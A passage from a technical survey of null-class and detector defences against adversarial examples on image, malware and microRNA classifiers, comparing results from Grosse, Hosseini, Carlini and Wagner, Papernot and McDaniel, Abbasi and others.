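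### Training the class

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a base classifier on clean data.
2. Attack the base classifier, starting from each training input, and store the resulting adversarial examples.
3. Label all of them null, whichever attack produced them.
4. Train a new classifier on both sets, with two-thirds clean inputs and one-third adversarial examples in each batch.

In this method, the defender builds the adversarial examples once, on a different network, whereas Hosseini and colleagues rebuilt theirs as the classifier changed. The new classifier therefore trains on transferred examples, very similar to those an attacker with an undefended surrogate would send, and never on examples built to get past its own null class.

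For MNIST, the researchers used FGSM at ε = 0.275 and JSMA with a limit of 200 altered pixels. JSMA usually stops long before that limit, after changing about 20 pixels on average.

Two of the datasets aren't images. DREBIN describes Android apps by yes-or-no features, such as whether an app makes a certain system call, and the classifier predicts whether an app is malware. The microRNA data contain five measurements from each of 3,966 blood samples, and the classifier predicts whether the patient has breast cancer.

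| Data | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, with null class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.0–98.8% |
| DREBIN | 97.7% | about 97.5% |
| MicroRNA | 95.4% | 93.4% |

On MNIST, the share of clean digits that didn't get their true label rose from 0.8% to between 1.2% and 2.0%. The false rejection rate was about 0.5%. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, the classifier would reject about five clean digits for every adversarial one.

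The small drop in accuracy on DREBIN is hard to interpret because Grosse and colleagues don't say how it divides between malicious and harmless apps. Only 5,560 of the 129,013 apps are malicious, so a classifier that called every app harmless would be 95.7% accurate. A drop of 0.2 points is about 26 apps in the test set. If all 26 were malware, the defence would have made the classifier miss nearly 5% more of the malware. On microRNA, the drop of 2 points is about eight blood samples, few enough that chance could account for much of it.

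### Direct attacks on the defended classifier

Grosse and colleagues first attacked the defended digit classifier as a white-box attacker would, using its own gradients.

| Attack on MNIST | Recovered | Detected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | 0.2% | 99.78% | 0.02% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.4 | 0% | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| JSMA, up to 80 pixels | 0.02% | 83.76% | 16.22% |

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence and also found that it detected nearly all examples from FGSM and JSMA. The FGSM results probably overstate how well it works, because FGSM can move an input straight into the null class. The researchers always set JSMA's target to the most probable ordinary label, and about one example in six then got a wrong label. Carlini and Wagner's own attack later evaded the null class completely, and in a revised version of their paper Grosse and colleagues concede that the defence is vulnerable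 to attacks of that kind.

On malware, the null class didn't stop the direct attack. Before the defence, JSMA succeeded 99.991% of the time by altering 2.3 features on average. Afterwards it still succeeded, but had to alter up to 5.8 features. The researchers count this 150% increase as a benefit because it makes the attack harder. That seems generous, since 5.8 features is only 0.6% of the 955 they used. The difficulty of altering a feature also depends on the app, and they let the attack alter any feature without checking that the malware still worked.

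They then tried a version of JSMA that chose features less well and had to alter 6.6 of them on average to fool the original classifier. After training on this version's examples, the classifier resisted it completely, even when the attack could alter 90 features. This is a much better result, but an attacker who knows both versions would use the other one.

The microRNA results depend on the type of model. Grosse and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network with the null class and attacked both with FGSM, scaling ε to the variance of each measurement.

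| ε | Error, logistic regression | Detected, logistic regression | Error, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.5% | 16.7% | 4.5% |
| 0.6 | 32.3% | 64.9% | 4.5% |
| 1.0 | 87.2% | 6.7% | 0.7% |

The network became safer as the changes grew, but the logistic regression detected most of the medium-sized changes and almost none of the largest, even though it had been trained on changes of that size. Grosse and colleagues attributed this to the limited capacity of such a simple model, and geometry suggests how this limits it. In a linear model, the inputs given the same label form a convex region, so any point on the line between two inputs in the region is also in it. A large FGSM step moves cancer samples past the healthy ones and healthy samples past the cancer ones. A null region covering both groups of altered samples would also have to cover many clean samples between them. At best,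 the model can reserve a strip in the middle for the null class, and large changes move inputs all the way across it.

### Training on one attack and facing another

An attacker may use a different attack from the one the defender trained on. Grosse and colleagues therefore trained the MNIST null class on examples from one attack and tested it on examples from the other.

| Null class trained on | Attack | Error |
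|---|---|---|
| JSMA | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 20.8% |
| JSMA | FGSM, ε = 0.275 | 2.95% |
| JSMA | FGSM, ε = 0.6 | 0.29% |
| FGSM | JSMA, up to 80 pixels | 90.37% |

A classifier whose outlier class was trained on JSMA examples stopped most FGSM examples, except at small ε. One trained on FGSM examples detected only 9.63% of the JSMA examples and mislabelled the rest, so it was barely safer than an undefended classifier.

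The FGSM-trained class had probably learned what FGSM does to a digit, and evidently not what makes an image misleading. At ε = 0.275, FGSM turns much of a digit's black background dark grey. A network can detect this haze without learning anything about the boundaries between labels. JSMA produces no such haze because it leaves nearly all of the background black. Carlini and Wagner found that another detector's success on MNIST relied on a similar cue. Pixels at the edge of a real digit image are almost always exactly zero, but in adversarial examples they often aren't. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, the same detector did not distinguish clean images from adversarial ones.

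To recognise JSMA examples, a network has to detect about twenty unusual pixels in an otherwise normal image. FGSM produces unusual pixels all over the image, so a network that has learned to recognise JSMA examples can also recognise FGSM examples, although less well when the changes are faint.

The mistakes on clean digits fit this explanation. After training on FGSM examples, the classifier confused the same digits as before, but after training on JSMA examples, it assigned many of the digits it got wrong to the null class. Grosse and colleagues suggest that FGSM examples lie off to one side of the real digits, while JSMA examples lie between the classes. If so, a null class that covers JSMA examples lies close to clean digits and will reject some of them, so broader protection also means more false rejections.

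Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, found a similar one-way pattern that same month with a different design, a small detector network attached to an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on an attack that takes many small steps also caught FGSM examples, but detectors trained on FGSM did not catch the many-step ones. Detectors also generalized from small changes to large ones, but not from large to small.

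They also tested detectors on photographs from ten classes of ImageNet, a large image collection. A detector trained on FGSM was only 61% accurate on one version of DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest boundary between labels. Guessing would give 50%. A detector trained on that version of DeepFool was 84% accurate on FGSM.

Training on the strongest and subtlest attack available is sensible but not reliable. On CIFAR-10, the detectors trained on DeepFool did poorly against the other attacks. Metzen and colleagues think generalisation depends mainly on whether different attacks choose consistently among the many possible changes, which a defender cannot control.

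Newer detectors generalise better, though they still do worse on unfamiliar attacks. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, measured 51 properties of an image, such as its edges and fine texture, and passed them to a small classifier. Its accuracy was 97.8% to 99.75% when the training and test attacks matched, and 86.17% to 99.6% when they differed. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, also report that their detector keeps much of its performance on unseen attacks. Both are separate detectors rather than extra outputs of the classifier.

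### Surrogates with and without a null class

For the transfer tests, Grosse and colleagues trained two surrogates on the target's training data. One was an ordinary classifier, and the other had a null class trained the same way as the target's. The table gives the target's error rates. In the microRNA rows, the surrogate and target are the same type of model.

| Target and attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
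|---|---|---|
| Digits, JSMA | 2.7% | about 6.7% |
| Digits, FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 1.61% | 0.72% |
| Malware, JSMA | 0.8% | 35.8% |
| MicroRNA, logistic regression, FGSM, ε = 1.0 | 22.5% | 57.1% |
| MicroRNA, neural network, FGSM, ε = 1.0 | 24.8% | 0.8% |

On both digits and malware, JSMA attacks were more effective when the attacker's surrogate was also defended with a null class. A defender who tested the malware classifier only against an undefended surrogate would have seen an error rate of 0.8% and a detection rate of 98.6%, and might have thought the problem solved. When the attacker added a null class to the surrogate, more than a third of the examples got past the classifier.

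The target's training helps to explain this. The target learned its null class from examples built on an undefended classifier, and an undefended surrogate produces similar examples. On a defended surrogate, JSMA has to find changes that produce an ordinary label instead of the null label. Many of these changes also fool the target, because both models learned their null class from the same kind of data.

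FGSM did worse from the defended surrogate than from the undefended one on digits and on the microRNA network. This is probably due more to the attack than to the surrogate. As in the direct tests, FGSM doesn't avoid the null class, so it may push examples into that class when the surrogate is defended. The detection rates on digits at ε = 0.1 support this, since the target detected 55.72% of the examples from the undefended surrogate and 81.64% of those from the defended one. An attacker with a defended surrogate would therefore do better to aim for an ordinary label.

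Grosse and colleagues concluded that their method is robust to transferred examples. Their figures support this for digits under these two attacks, but the malware result is evidence against it, because the protection there depended heavily on the attacker not knowing about the null class or not copying it. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) raises the same concern about defences in general, warning that revealing that a model is defended may make transferred attacks more effective.

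### Hard labels compared with graded ones

Hosseini and colleagues expected hard labels to lower accuracy on clean data. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by 0.4 to 1.2 points with hard labels and rose by 0.11 points with graded ones. But the two methods also differ in their networks, their label smoothing and how often they rebuild the adversarial examples. Neither team compared the two kinds of label under otherwise equal conditions, so the grading may account for only part of the gap.

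The hard label was also less strict in practice than it sounds. The FGSM training set contained only clean digits and digits altered by 0.275, so the classifier never had to reject a digit that FGSM had barely changed, and its training did not specify how to label intermediate changes. At ε = 0.1, it gave 42.67% of the digits from the undefended surrogate their true label and rejected most of the others. Graded labels let the defender choose how large a change should trigger the null label. Training on JSMA examples, which have about twenty altered pixels and are much closer to clean digits, did send clean digits to the null class, much as Hosseini and colleagues had feared.

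The scoring determines how much the early rejections matter. Under the penalty that Chen and colleagues propose, with t = 1 and a largest allowed change of 0.4, rejecting a digit altered by 0.1 counts as 0.75 of a wrong label. The target then receives 43% of the maximum penalty on FGSM examples from the undefended surrogate, instead of 1.6%, and 62% on those from the defended surrogate, instead of 0.7%. By this measure, the defended surrogate produces the stronger attack with FGSM as well, because its examples make the target reject more digits that a person could still read.

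## The attack that defeated the outlier class

Grosse and colleagues tested their outlier class against FGSM and JSMA. Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence and tried their own stronger attack. It succeeded on every digit when they had the classifier's parameters, and 98% of the time when they knew only how the defender had trained the classifier.

### Weighing distance against loss

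Carlini and Wagner had published the attack the year before, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). The attacker chooses a wrong label t and looks for the altered input x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term is the squared L2 distance from the original input x. The second is a loss ℓ, weighted by a constant c, that falls as the classifier comes closer to predicting t. If c is too small, the best solution leaves the input almost unchanged, and the label stays the same. If c is too large, the label changes but the input moves further than necessary. The attacker finds a good value by binary search, rerunning the whole attack for each value. In the 2016 experiments, each run took 10,000 steps of gradient descent, whereas FGSM takes one step.

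The loss is

ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z_i : i ≠ t} − Z_t, −κ )

Z stands for the raw scores. The inner maximum is the score of the strongest competitor to t. The loss is positive while that competitor leads and negative once t leads. The outer maximum stops the loss from falling below −κ. Once t leads by κ, a larger lead no longer lowers the loss, so the attack can improve only by reducing the distance.

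The attacker sets a larger κ to make the classifier more confident in the wrong label, t. With κ = 0, the classifier only just chooses t. A lead of κ in the raw scores makes t at least e^κ times as probable as any other label, which is about 148 times for κ = 5. Carlini and Wagner call inputs built with a large κ high-confidence adversarial examples.

Using raw scores matters because probabilities can change by several orders of magnitude during a search, so no single c keeps the loss and the distance in balance. Relying on probabilities can also make an attack fail, as the 2016 paper shows with a defence called defensive distillation. This defence made a network's raw scores roughly a hundred times larger, which pushed the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounded their gradients to zero. Older attacks then failed, with JSMA's success rate on digits falling from 91% to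 0.5%. The attack on raw scores still succeeded every time with only slightly larger changes, so the defence had not made the network much harder to mislead.

The older attacks were also weak against ordinary networks. On undefended digit classifiers, FGSM produced a chosen wrong label only 42% of the time on average, no matter how large the change. JSMA had to change about 50 pixels on average, while an L0 version of the new attack needed 16.

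### The null class as one more competitor

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier with a null class to label a 7 as a 2. In this invented example, the other eight digits always score below 1.

| Image | Score for 7 | Score for 2 | Score for null | Loss, κ = 0 | Loss, κ = 5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Slightly altered | 5 | 5.5 | 7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Null |
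| Altered more | 4 | 6.5 | 6 | 0 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Altered most | 2 | 9 | 4 | 0 | −5 | 2 |

In the second row, the score for 2 is already higher than the score for 7, so the attack would have succeeded on an undefended classifier with the same digit scores. Here the null class has the highest score, which makes it the strongest competitor, so the loss becomes the null score minus the score for 2. The next gradient step lowers the null score and raises the score for 2. By the third row, the classifier predicts 2.

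The attacker doesn't need to change the formula to do this, because the inner maximum covers every output except t, including an eleventh. FGSM has no such term, so it does nothing to avoid the null class.

A null class could still help if every input that scores high for 2 and low for null were far from a real 7. The distance an attacker has to move an input is therefore the best measure of the defence's effectiveness.

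### Three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner tested the outlier class against three attackers. The first doesn't know about the defence and attacks an ordinary classifier. The second knows everything, including the parameters. The third knows how the defender trained the classifier but has neither its parameters nor its exact training data.

To be fair to the defence, they trained its null class on examples from their own attack. On digits, the defended classifier then detected 98.5% of the examples from the attacker unaware of the defence. It gave about half of the rest their true label, so its error rate under the scoring used for null classes was about 0.75%. Although trained only on examples aimed at any wrong label, the null class also recognised examples aimed at a particular one.

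The defence already failed at this first level on CIFAR-10, for which Grosse and colleagues had claimed no protection. It detected 70% of adversarial examples only when it also rejected 40% of clean photographs, while rejecting 40% of all inputs at random would have caught 40% of the attacks.

Carlini and Wagner, with full knowledge of the defence, ran the attack directly on the defended digit classifier and succeeded 100% of the time. The mean L2 distance was 2.26, compared with 2.05 for the undefended classifier. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, that is a change of about 0.08 per pixel instead of 0.07. On CIFAR-10, the defence increased the distance by less than 5%.

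Given these results, most of the protection that Grosse and colleagues measured was probably due to the weakness of the attacks they used. Differences between the two versions of the defence could explain some of the gap in results, but Carlini and Wagner's version also did well against FGSM and JSMA.

### Transfer between two defended classifiers

For the third attacker, Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training set in half and trained a classifier with a null class on each half. The first classifier was the attacker's surrogate and the second was the target. They used the surrogate's parameters to build adversarial examples, then submitted these to the target without querying it beforehand.

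The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with a mean L2 distance of 5.3. When neither classifier had a null class, the success rate was the same and the mean distance was 5.1, so the defence made the attacker change the digits by about 4% more.

Both distances are more than twice those of the direct attack, because the attacker has to allow for differences between the two models. An example that only just crosses the surrogate's boundary may not cross the target's. A larger κ puts the example well past the surrogate's boundary. The 2016 paper measured how κ affects transfer between two undefended digit classifiers, also trained on separate halves of the data. The share of examples that transferred rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%.

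This is the most direct of the three tests of whether null labelling blocks transfer. Hosseini and colleagues designed the defence for systems that hide their parameters, so a defender could dismiss the direct attack as out of scope. The unaware attacker is in scope but too easy to stop, since anyone who reads about the defence can add a null class to their own surrogate. The third attacker has no more access to the target than a blind attacker does, so a null class that blocked transfer should have stopped this attack or at least made it much harder.

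Adding a null class did not make hiding the parameters more useful to the defender. Hiding them made the attacker move each digit about 2.5 times as far without a null class (5.1 against 2.05) and about 2.3 times as far with one (5.3 against 2.26).

In Grosse and colleagues' test with a defended surrogate, JSMA caused an error rate of only about 6.7% on digits, even though the surrogate was trained on the target's training data. Carlini and Wagner's attacker knew less about the target's data and did far better, so the stronger attack probably accounts for most of the difference.

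The third attacker had some advantages. The surrogate had as much training data as the target, tens of thousands of labelled digits, whereas the attacker in Hosseini and colleagues' tests had 150. A distance of 5.3 is also a fairly large change for a digit, or about 0.19 per pixel. But it is no larger than the changes Hosseini and colleagues allowed. Their strongest FGSM attack shifted each pixel by 0.2, for an L2 distance of up to 5.6, and turning 157 black pixels white gives a distance of about 12.5.

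### Treating a separate detector as an extra class

Many defences leave the classifier alone and add a second network that judges whether an input is adversarial. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) proposed one of these, trained on nearly the same data as the outlier class. An attacker then has to mislead two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner reduced this to the problem they had already solved by combining the two into a single classifier with one more output:

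- G(x)_i = Z_F(x)_i for each ordinary label i
- G(x)_null = (Z_D(x) + 1) · max_j Z_F(x)_j

Z_F holds the classifier's raw scores, and Z_D is the detector's raw score, which is positive if the detector classifies the input as adversarial. Suppose the classifier's highest score is 8, for the label the attacker wants. If Z_D is 0.25, the null score is (1 + 0.25) × 8 = 10, so the combined classifier outputs null. If the attacker lowers Z_D to −0.25, the null score falls to 6, and the combined classifier outputs the attacker's label. As long as the highest ordinary score is positive, the combined classifier outputs null exactly when the detector would reject the input.

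Multiplying by the highest score keeps the null score on the same scale as the others. If the attacker had used Z_D as the eleventh score, 0.25 would have been less than 8, and the combined classifier would have accepted an input that the detector rejects. The shared scale also makes it easier to find a value of c that works throughout the search.

The attack on G succeeded 100% of the time against Gong and colleagues' detector on digits, with a mean distance of 2.31. It also defeated Metzen and colleagues' detector, which takes the classifier's internal layers as input. On CIFAR-10, the mean distance rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the altered photographs still looked the same as the originals. When the attacker had access to the classifier but not the detector, examples built to get past one copy of the detector got past another 84% of the time, or 98% with high-confidence examples.

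These results suggest that it makes little difference whether the defender puts the rejection decision inside the classifier or in a separate network. In either case, the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the decision and include the decision in the loss.

The construction failed once, against a defence proposed by Feinman and colleagues (2017), which runs a network many times with random parts switched off and rejects inputs on which the answers vary. When Carlini and Wagner built G from this measure of variation, the defence still detected 60% of the adversarial examples. The measure depended on probabilities instead of raw scores, so again no value of c worked well. They then dropped G and added up the loss over several fixed versions of the network, each with different parts switched off. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, though on digits the mean distance was 3.68 instead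 of 2.05.

### What carries over to graded labels

Carlini and Wagner did not test the graded null labels of Hosseini and colleagues, and apparently no one has tested them directly since. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, the survey that ranked this defence above all others, appeared eleven months after Carlini and Wagner presented their results.

In principle, the same form of attack can be used against a classifier trained with graded labels. A digit classifier trained this way also has eleven raw scores, and an attacker who knows its parameters can minimise the same loss because the training does not hide the gradients. An attacker without the parameters can minimise that loss on a surrogate trained with graded labels.

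The success rates against the outlier class don't apply to the null class, because the two were trained on different examples. Hosseini and colleagues trained the null class on inputs altered to avoid rejection, which could make it harder to defeat. But those inputs came from a much cruder attack than Carlini and Wagner's, which takes thousands of steps and can alter every pixel slightly.

Hosseini's 2019 redesign provides some indirect evidence. It mislabelled only about 5% of adversarial photographs transferred from a defended surrogate, far fewer than the attack's 98% success rate against the outlier class would suggest. But Hosseini ran this test himself and limited the largest change to any pixel, and the redesign uses different labels and a different training attack from the 2017 method.

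*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* recommends that anyone proposing a defence build high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended model and show that they fail to transfer to the defended one. This test would suit the 2017 version, which was meant to stop transferred examples, and the attacker would not need to know about the null class. Hosseini and colleagues cite the paper, but none of their attacks aimed to make the wrong label beat the others by a set margin.

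### Joint attacks on the detectors of 2026

Researchers now routinely attack the classifier and the detector together, but a weak joint attack can be as misleading as FGSM was. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences from leading conferences, all of which had already been tested by their developers with adaptive attacks. No single attack strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

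Some prominent results still come from tests with attacks that are not adapted to the detector. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, combine three signals from a fixed classifier, including how much its answer changes when the image is flipped or cropped. On all four networks they tried, their detector separated attacked images from ordinary ones better on average than 15 earlier methods. They state that the attacks in this comparison do not adapt to the detector, so the comparison corresponds to Carlini and Wagner's unaware attacker.

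Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, set a harder test. They keep the classifier fixed and train a copy of it as a verifier. The system rejects an input if the verifier assigns too little probability to the classifier's label, with thresholds set to reject about 5% of clean images. They train the verifier on images altered to mislead both models at once.

The evaluation used CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which contain photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. For each attack, the researchers kept 1,000 examples that the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label, and counted how many the detector accepted. The L-infinity attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

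| Detector and attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, L-infinity attack | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Verifier, L2 attack | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |
| Confidence threshold, L-infinity attack | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |

The verifier clearly outperforms a confidence threshold and three other older detectors, which accepted 97% to 100% of the examples built against them. Still, more than half of the L-infinity attacks got past it. Under a stricter 1% limit on false rejections, which Carlini and Wagner recommended reporting, the verifier caught only 21.5% of these attacks on CIFAR-10.

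The L2 results partly reflect the limits the researchers chose. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing every one by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of at most 1.74, while the L2 attack could go up to 3.0. This larger limit may explain much of the attack's success on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. STL-10 photographs have 27,648 values at full size. If the researchers used them at that size, the L-infinity limit would allow an L2 distance of up to 5.2, and the L2 attack was the more restricted of the two. The verifier had also trained only on L-infinity examples, so the effect of the limit is confounded with that of an unfamiliar attack.

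In the same study, the share of CIFAR-10 attacks that got through rose from 53.8% to 99.8% when the researchers left out the training on images altered to mislead the verifier. Rebuilding adversarial examples against the current version of a defence, as Hosseini and colleagues did with their graded null labels, therefore seems to help considerably, although more than half of the attacks here succeeded even with this training.

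In another study, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, moved a detector from one classifier to another without retraining all of it. Their joint attack maximises

(classifier's loss on the true label) − (detector's loss on the label "clean")

The attack reduced the classifiers' accuracy from 85% to about 9%. The transferred detector had an average ROC-AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for one trained from scratch. ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. At a fixed threshold, the detector classified 70.8% of images correctly. That figure combines missed attacks with false rejections, and Carlini and Wagner had warned that a useful detector and a useless one can have the same accuracy.

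The joint attack may also have been weaker than it could have been. The detector's ROC-AUC was 0.836 against one-step FGSM but 0.912 against an attack with 100 steps, although more steps should make an attack harder to detect, or at least no easier. The attack's formula may explain this, because the classifier's loss can grow without limit, while the detector's loss can't fall below zero. Once the classifier is wrong, the attack can still improve its score by raising the classifier's loss further, even if this makes the image easier to detect. Carlini and Wagner's loss avoids this by stopping at −κ, and their search also adjusts the weight c, whereas this attack used fixed, equal weights for both losses.

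The batch test of Zhou and colleagues was harder to defeat. It combines their measures of feature spread and response to noise, and is set to have a 5% chance of flagging a clean batch. The adaptive attack raises the classifier's loss while keeping the tested statistic close to its value on clean images. The table gives the share of fully adversarial batches that each test flagged when the attack changed no pixel by more than 4/255.

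| Test | Ordinary attack, 10 images | Adaptive attack, 10 images | Adaptive attack, 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread alone | 100% | 18.6% | 32.6% |
| Response to noise alone | 48.6% | 38.8% | 71.4% |
| Both combined | 100% | 81.8% | 99.8% |

The test based on the spread of features appeared perfect until the attack targeted it. The combined test's performance dropped much less, presumably because keeping both statistics normal while still misleading the classifier is difficult. These batches contained only adversarial examples, but an attacker can mix a few of them with ordinary inputs. When 80% of the inputs in each batch of 50 were clean, the combined test flagged only 35% of batches, even though the attack did not try to evade it.

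## Null classes trained without adversarial examples

A null class trained on adversarial examples tends to learn the traces of one particular attack, as the outlier class of Grosse and colleagues did with FGSM's grey haze. Several researchers have tried to avoid this by training the class on printed letters, unrelated photographs, random noise or two digits blended together. This also takes less computation, because the defender never has to run an attack. One worry is that nobody designed these images to fool a classifier. Networks trained to reject random noise had already proved easy to fool with noise altered by a single FGSM step.

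### Null probabilities from uncertain digits

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, used no extra images at all. In defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner had defeated the year before, a second network trains on labels produced by a first network of the same design. The extended version adds a null class to the second network and works in three steps:

1. Train the first network on clean inputs in the usual way.
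2. Run every training input through it N times with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each pass, and measure how much the raw scores vary.
3. Train the second network on the same inputs, with a null probability that grows with this variation.

The variation for an input x is

σ(x) = (1/N) · Σ_m Σ_j (z_j^m(x) − z̄_j(x))²

Here z_j^m is the score for label j on pass m, and z̄_j is its average over all the passes. The target for the second network is then

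- true label: 1 − α · σ(x) / σ_max
- null class: α · σ(x) / σ_max
- every other label: 0

σ_max is the largest variation found in the data, and α sets how much the uncertainty counts. Papernot and McDaniel used α = 0.9 and N = 20. More than about 20 passes brought no further benefit.

For example, if a network with two labels gives the scores (6, 2) and (4, 4) on two passes, the averages are 5 and 3, and every score is 1 away from its average. The squared differences add up to 2 on each pass, and σ is 2. If σ_max is 8, the null probability is 0.9 × 2/8 = 0.225 and the true label gets 0.775. An input with σ = 6 would get 0.675 for null and 0.325 for its true label, so the second network should learn to reject it. Null gets a higher probability than the true label when σ is above about 56% of σ_max.

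Hosseini and colleagues use graded labels, basing the null probability on how far the defender has altered an input. In this method the defender alters no inputs, and only clean digits that the first network finds difficult have a high null probability. The method relies on the second network extending this pattern to inputs far from the training data. It also depends on the most uncertain digit in the set, since one very unusual digit would raise σ_max and lower the null probability of all the others.

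Papernot and McDaniel added a further term to the loss to deal with very small changes:

−γ · max( max{z_j : j is a wrong label} − z_true, κ )

They set κ to 40. As printed, the term is constant unless a wrong label leads the true one by more than 40, and beyond that it rewards the wrong label for leading further. Presumably the formula has a sign error and was meant to reward the true label for leading.

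On MNIST, the second network labelled 97.28% of clean digits correctly, compared with 98.41% for the same design without the defence. It rejected fewer than 1% of clean digits, so it mislabelled more than 1.72%, slightly above the undefended network's 1.59%. It is a little surprising that a null class trained on difficult digits did not reduce mistakes on clean ones.

The researchers then attacked the second network directly, using its parameters, with a fast gradient attack, JSMA and a version of the Carlini and Wagner attack. The last two targeted a randomly chosen digit and never null, so they had to get past the null class to succeed. An undefended network had error rates of 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% under the three attacks. The defended network recovered or detected a large share of the fast gradient and JSMA examples with an L2 distance below 4. The Carlini and Wagner attack still had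 an "evasion window" at confidence margins κ between 2 and 2.5, which an attacker can exploit because they choose κ.

Larger changes also got past the defence more often. Papernot and McDaniel observed that at distances above 5 the digits themselves begin to change, with the wrong digit showing faintly or part of the right one disappearing. The digits that Carlini and Wagner transferred between two defended classifiers had a mean distance of 5.3, which is around this limit.

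In the transfer tests, the attacker's surrogate had the same design and training data as the target. Whether or not the surrogate had the defence, the error rates were close to those of the direct attacks, although the target rejected somewhat more of the transferred examples. Papernot and McDaniel took this as a good sign, because their defence did not appear to merely hide the gradients that attacks follow. Some defences do that without removing the errors, and examples from a surrogate then work much better than direct attacks. But the result is disappointing for anyone hoping to stop transferred attacks, because hiding the parameters helped the defender very little. The attacker did have an unusually good surrogate, and the researchers noted that the Carlini and Wagner examples transferred less well between different network designs. They called their evaluation preliminary.

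### Shrinking the regions that get a label

In *Controlling Over-Generalization and Its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection*, Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2018) argue that adversarial examples and confident labels for unrelated images both occur because an ordinary classifier also labels the unused space around real inputs. They call the extra output a dustbin class and think adversarial examples alone cover too little of the unused space to train it.

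Their example is a two-label problem in which the real inputs form two crescents on a plane. An ordinary network divides the whole plane between the two labels. If the null samples lie along the boundary, where many adversarial examples are, the network learns a narrow null strip and still assigns one of the two labels to everything beyond the crescents. If the null samples form a tight cluster beside one crescent, the network still divides most of the plane between the two labels. It confines each label to the area near its own crescent only if the null samples are spread evenly around both crescents.

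In *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, Roos (2020) demonstrated the same effect on images of three pixels, which are small enough to map completely. Each image contains a "down ramp", with neighbouring pixel values of 2/3 and 1/3, or an "up ramp", with 1/3 and 2/3. The ramp can be on the left or the right, and random noise shifts each pixel by up to 0.05. The real ramps fill less than 0.5 per cent of the cube of possible images. Roos trained a small network on ramps alone and tested it on a grid of points throughout the cube. The network gave every point one of the two labels, and in many places the region for one label came close to real examples of the other.

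If the boundary runs halfway between a down ramp and an up ramp in the same position, the attacker has to shift each of the two pixels by only 1/6, or about 0.17. This produces an image with two nearly equal pixels that is not really a ramp of either kind.

Roos next replaced half the training images with random noise labelled null. The network quickly learned to recognise ramps, and their regions then shrank over most of the training. When training stopped after 30 epochs, the regions fitted closely around the real ramps and the network was still improving. If the regions fitted perfectly, an attacker would have to shift both pixels by about 0.28 to reach the other label. The image would then really be a ramp of the other kind, so it would no longer count as an adversarial example.

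Random noise can fill a cube but not the space of digit images. Roos calculated that there are more than 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 possible shades per pixel. A digit classifier that Roos trained with noise as its only null samples resisted FGSM examples only slightly better than an undefended classifier.

Adversarial examples lie close to real inputs, so a classifier could reject most of the unused space and still mislabel adversarial examples. In experiments by Abbasi and colleagues, a digit classifier with a null class trained on printed letters rejected 99.96% of new letters, but only 4.72% of digits altered by DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary. It gave most of the other altered digits a wrong label.

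### The dustbin class on digits and photographs

The full design trains the dustbin class on two kinds of image. The first is natural images from outside the task. For MNIST, Abbasi and colleagues used 10,000 printed letters from A to J. For CIFAR-10, they used 15,000 photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, after removing vehicles and several groups of mammals that overlap with the CIFAR-10 labels.

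The second kind is a blend of two images with different labels. For each chosen image, the defender finds the most similar image with another label, by comparing features in a late layer of an ordinary network, and averages the two pixel by pixel. The reasoning is that an adversarial example also contains features of two classes, the true one and the one the attacker wants. The blends use equal shares of both images because unequal blends look too much like clean inputs, and training on them leads the classifier to reject clean inputs as well.

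In *Towards Dependable Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs) with Out-distribution Learning*, Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2018) tested their classifiers on adversarial examples built on an undefended surrogate. They reported that classifiers trained with both kinds of null image correctly labelled or rejected more than 95% of the altered digits and more than 75% of the altered photographs, averaged over five attacks. With outside images alone, the averages were about 58% and 68%. The undefended network already labelled 44% of the altered photographs correctly.

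The longer paper compares several ways of filling the class. The table gives error rates, with "photographs" meaning CIFAR-10.

| Null class trained on | Digits, DeepFool | Digits, Carlini–Wagner attack | Photographs, FGSM | Photographs, DeepFool | Photographs, Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No null class | 98.1% | 77.5% | 63.8% | 43.2% | 57.5% |
| Many-step FGSM examples | 58.1% | 54.0% | 0% | 39.4% | 54.0% |
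| Outside images | 83.8% | 66.5% | 31.3% | 22.6% | 35.0% |
| Blends | 12.1% | 29.5% | 54.1% | 40.4% | 43.5% |
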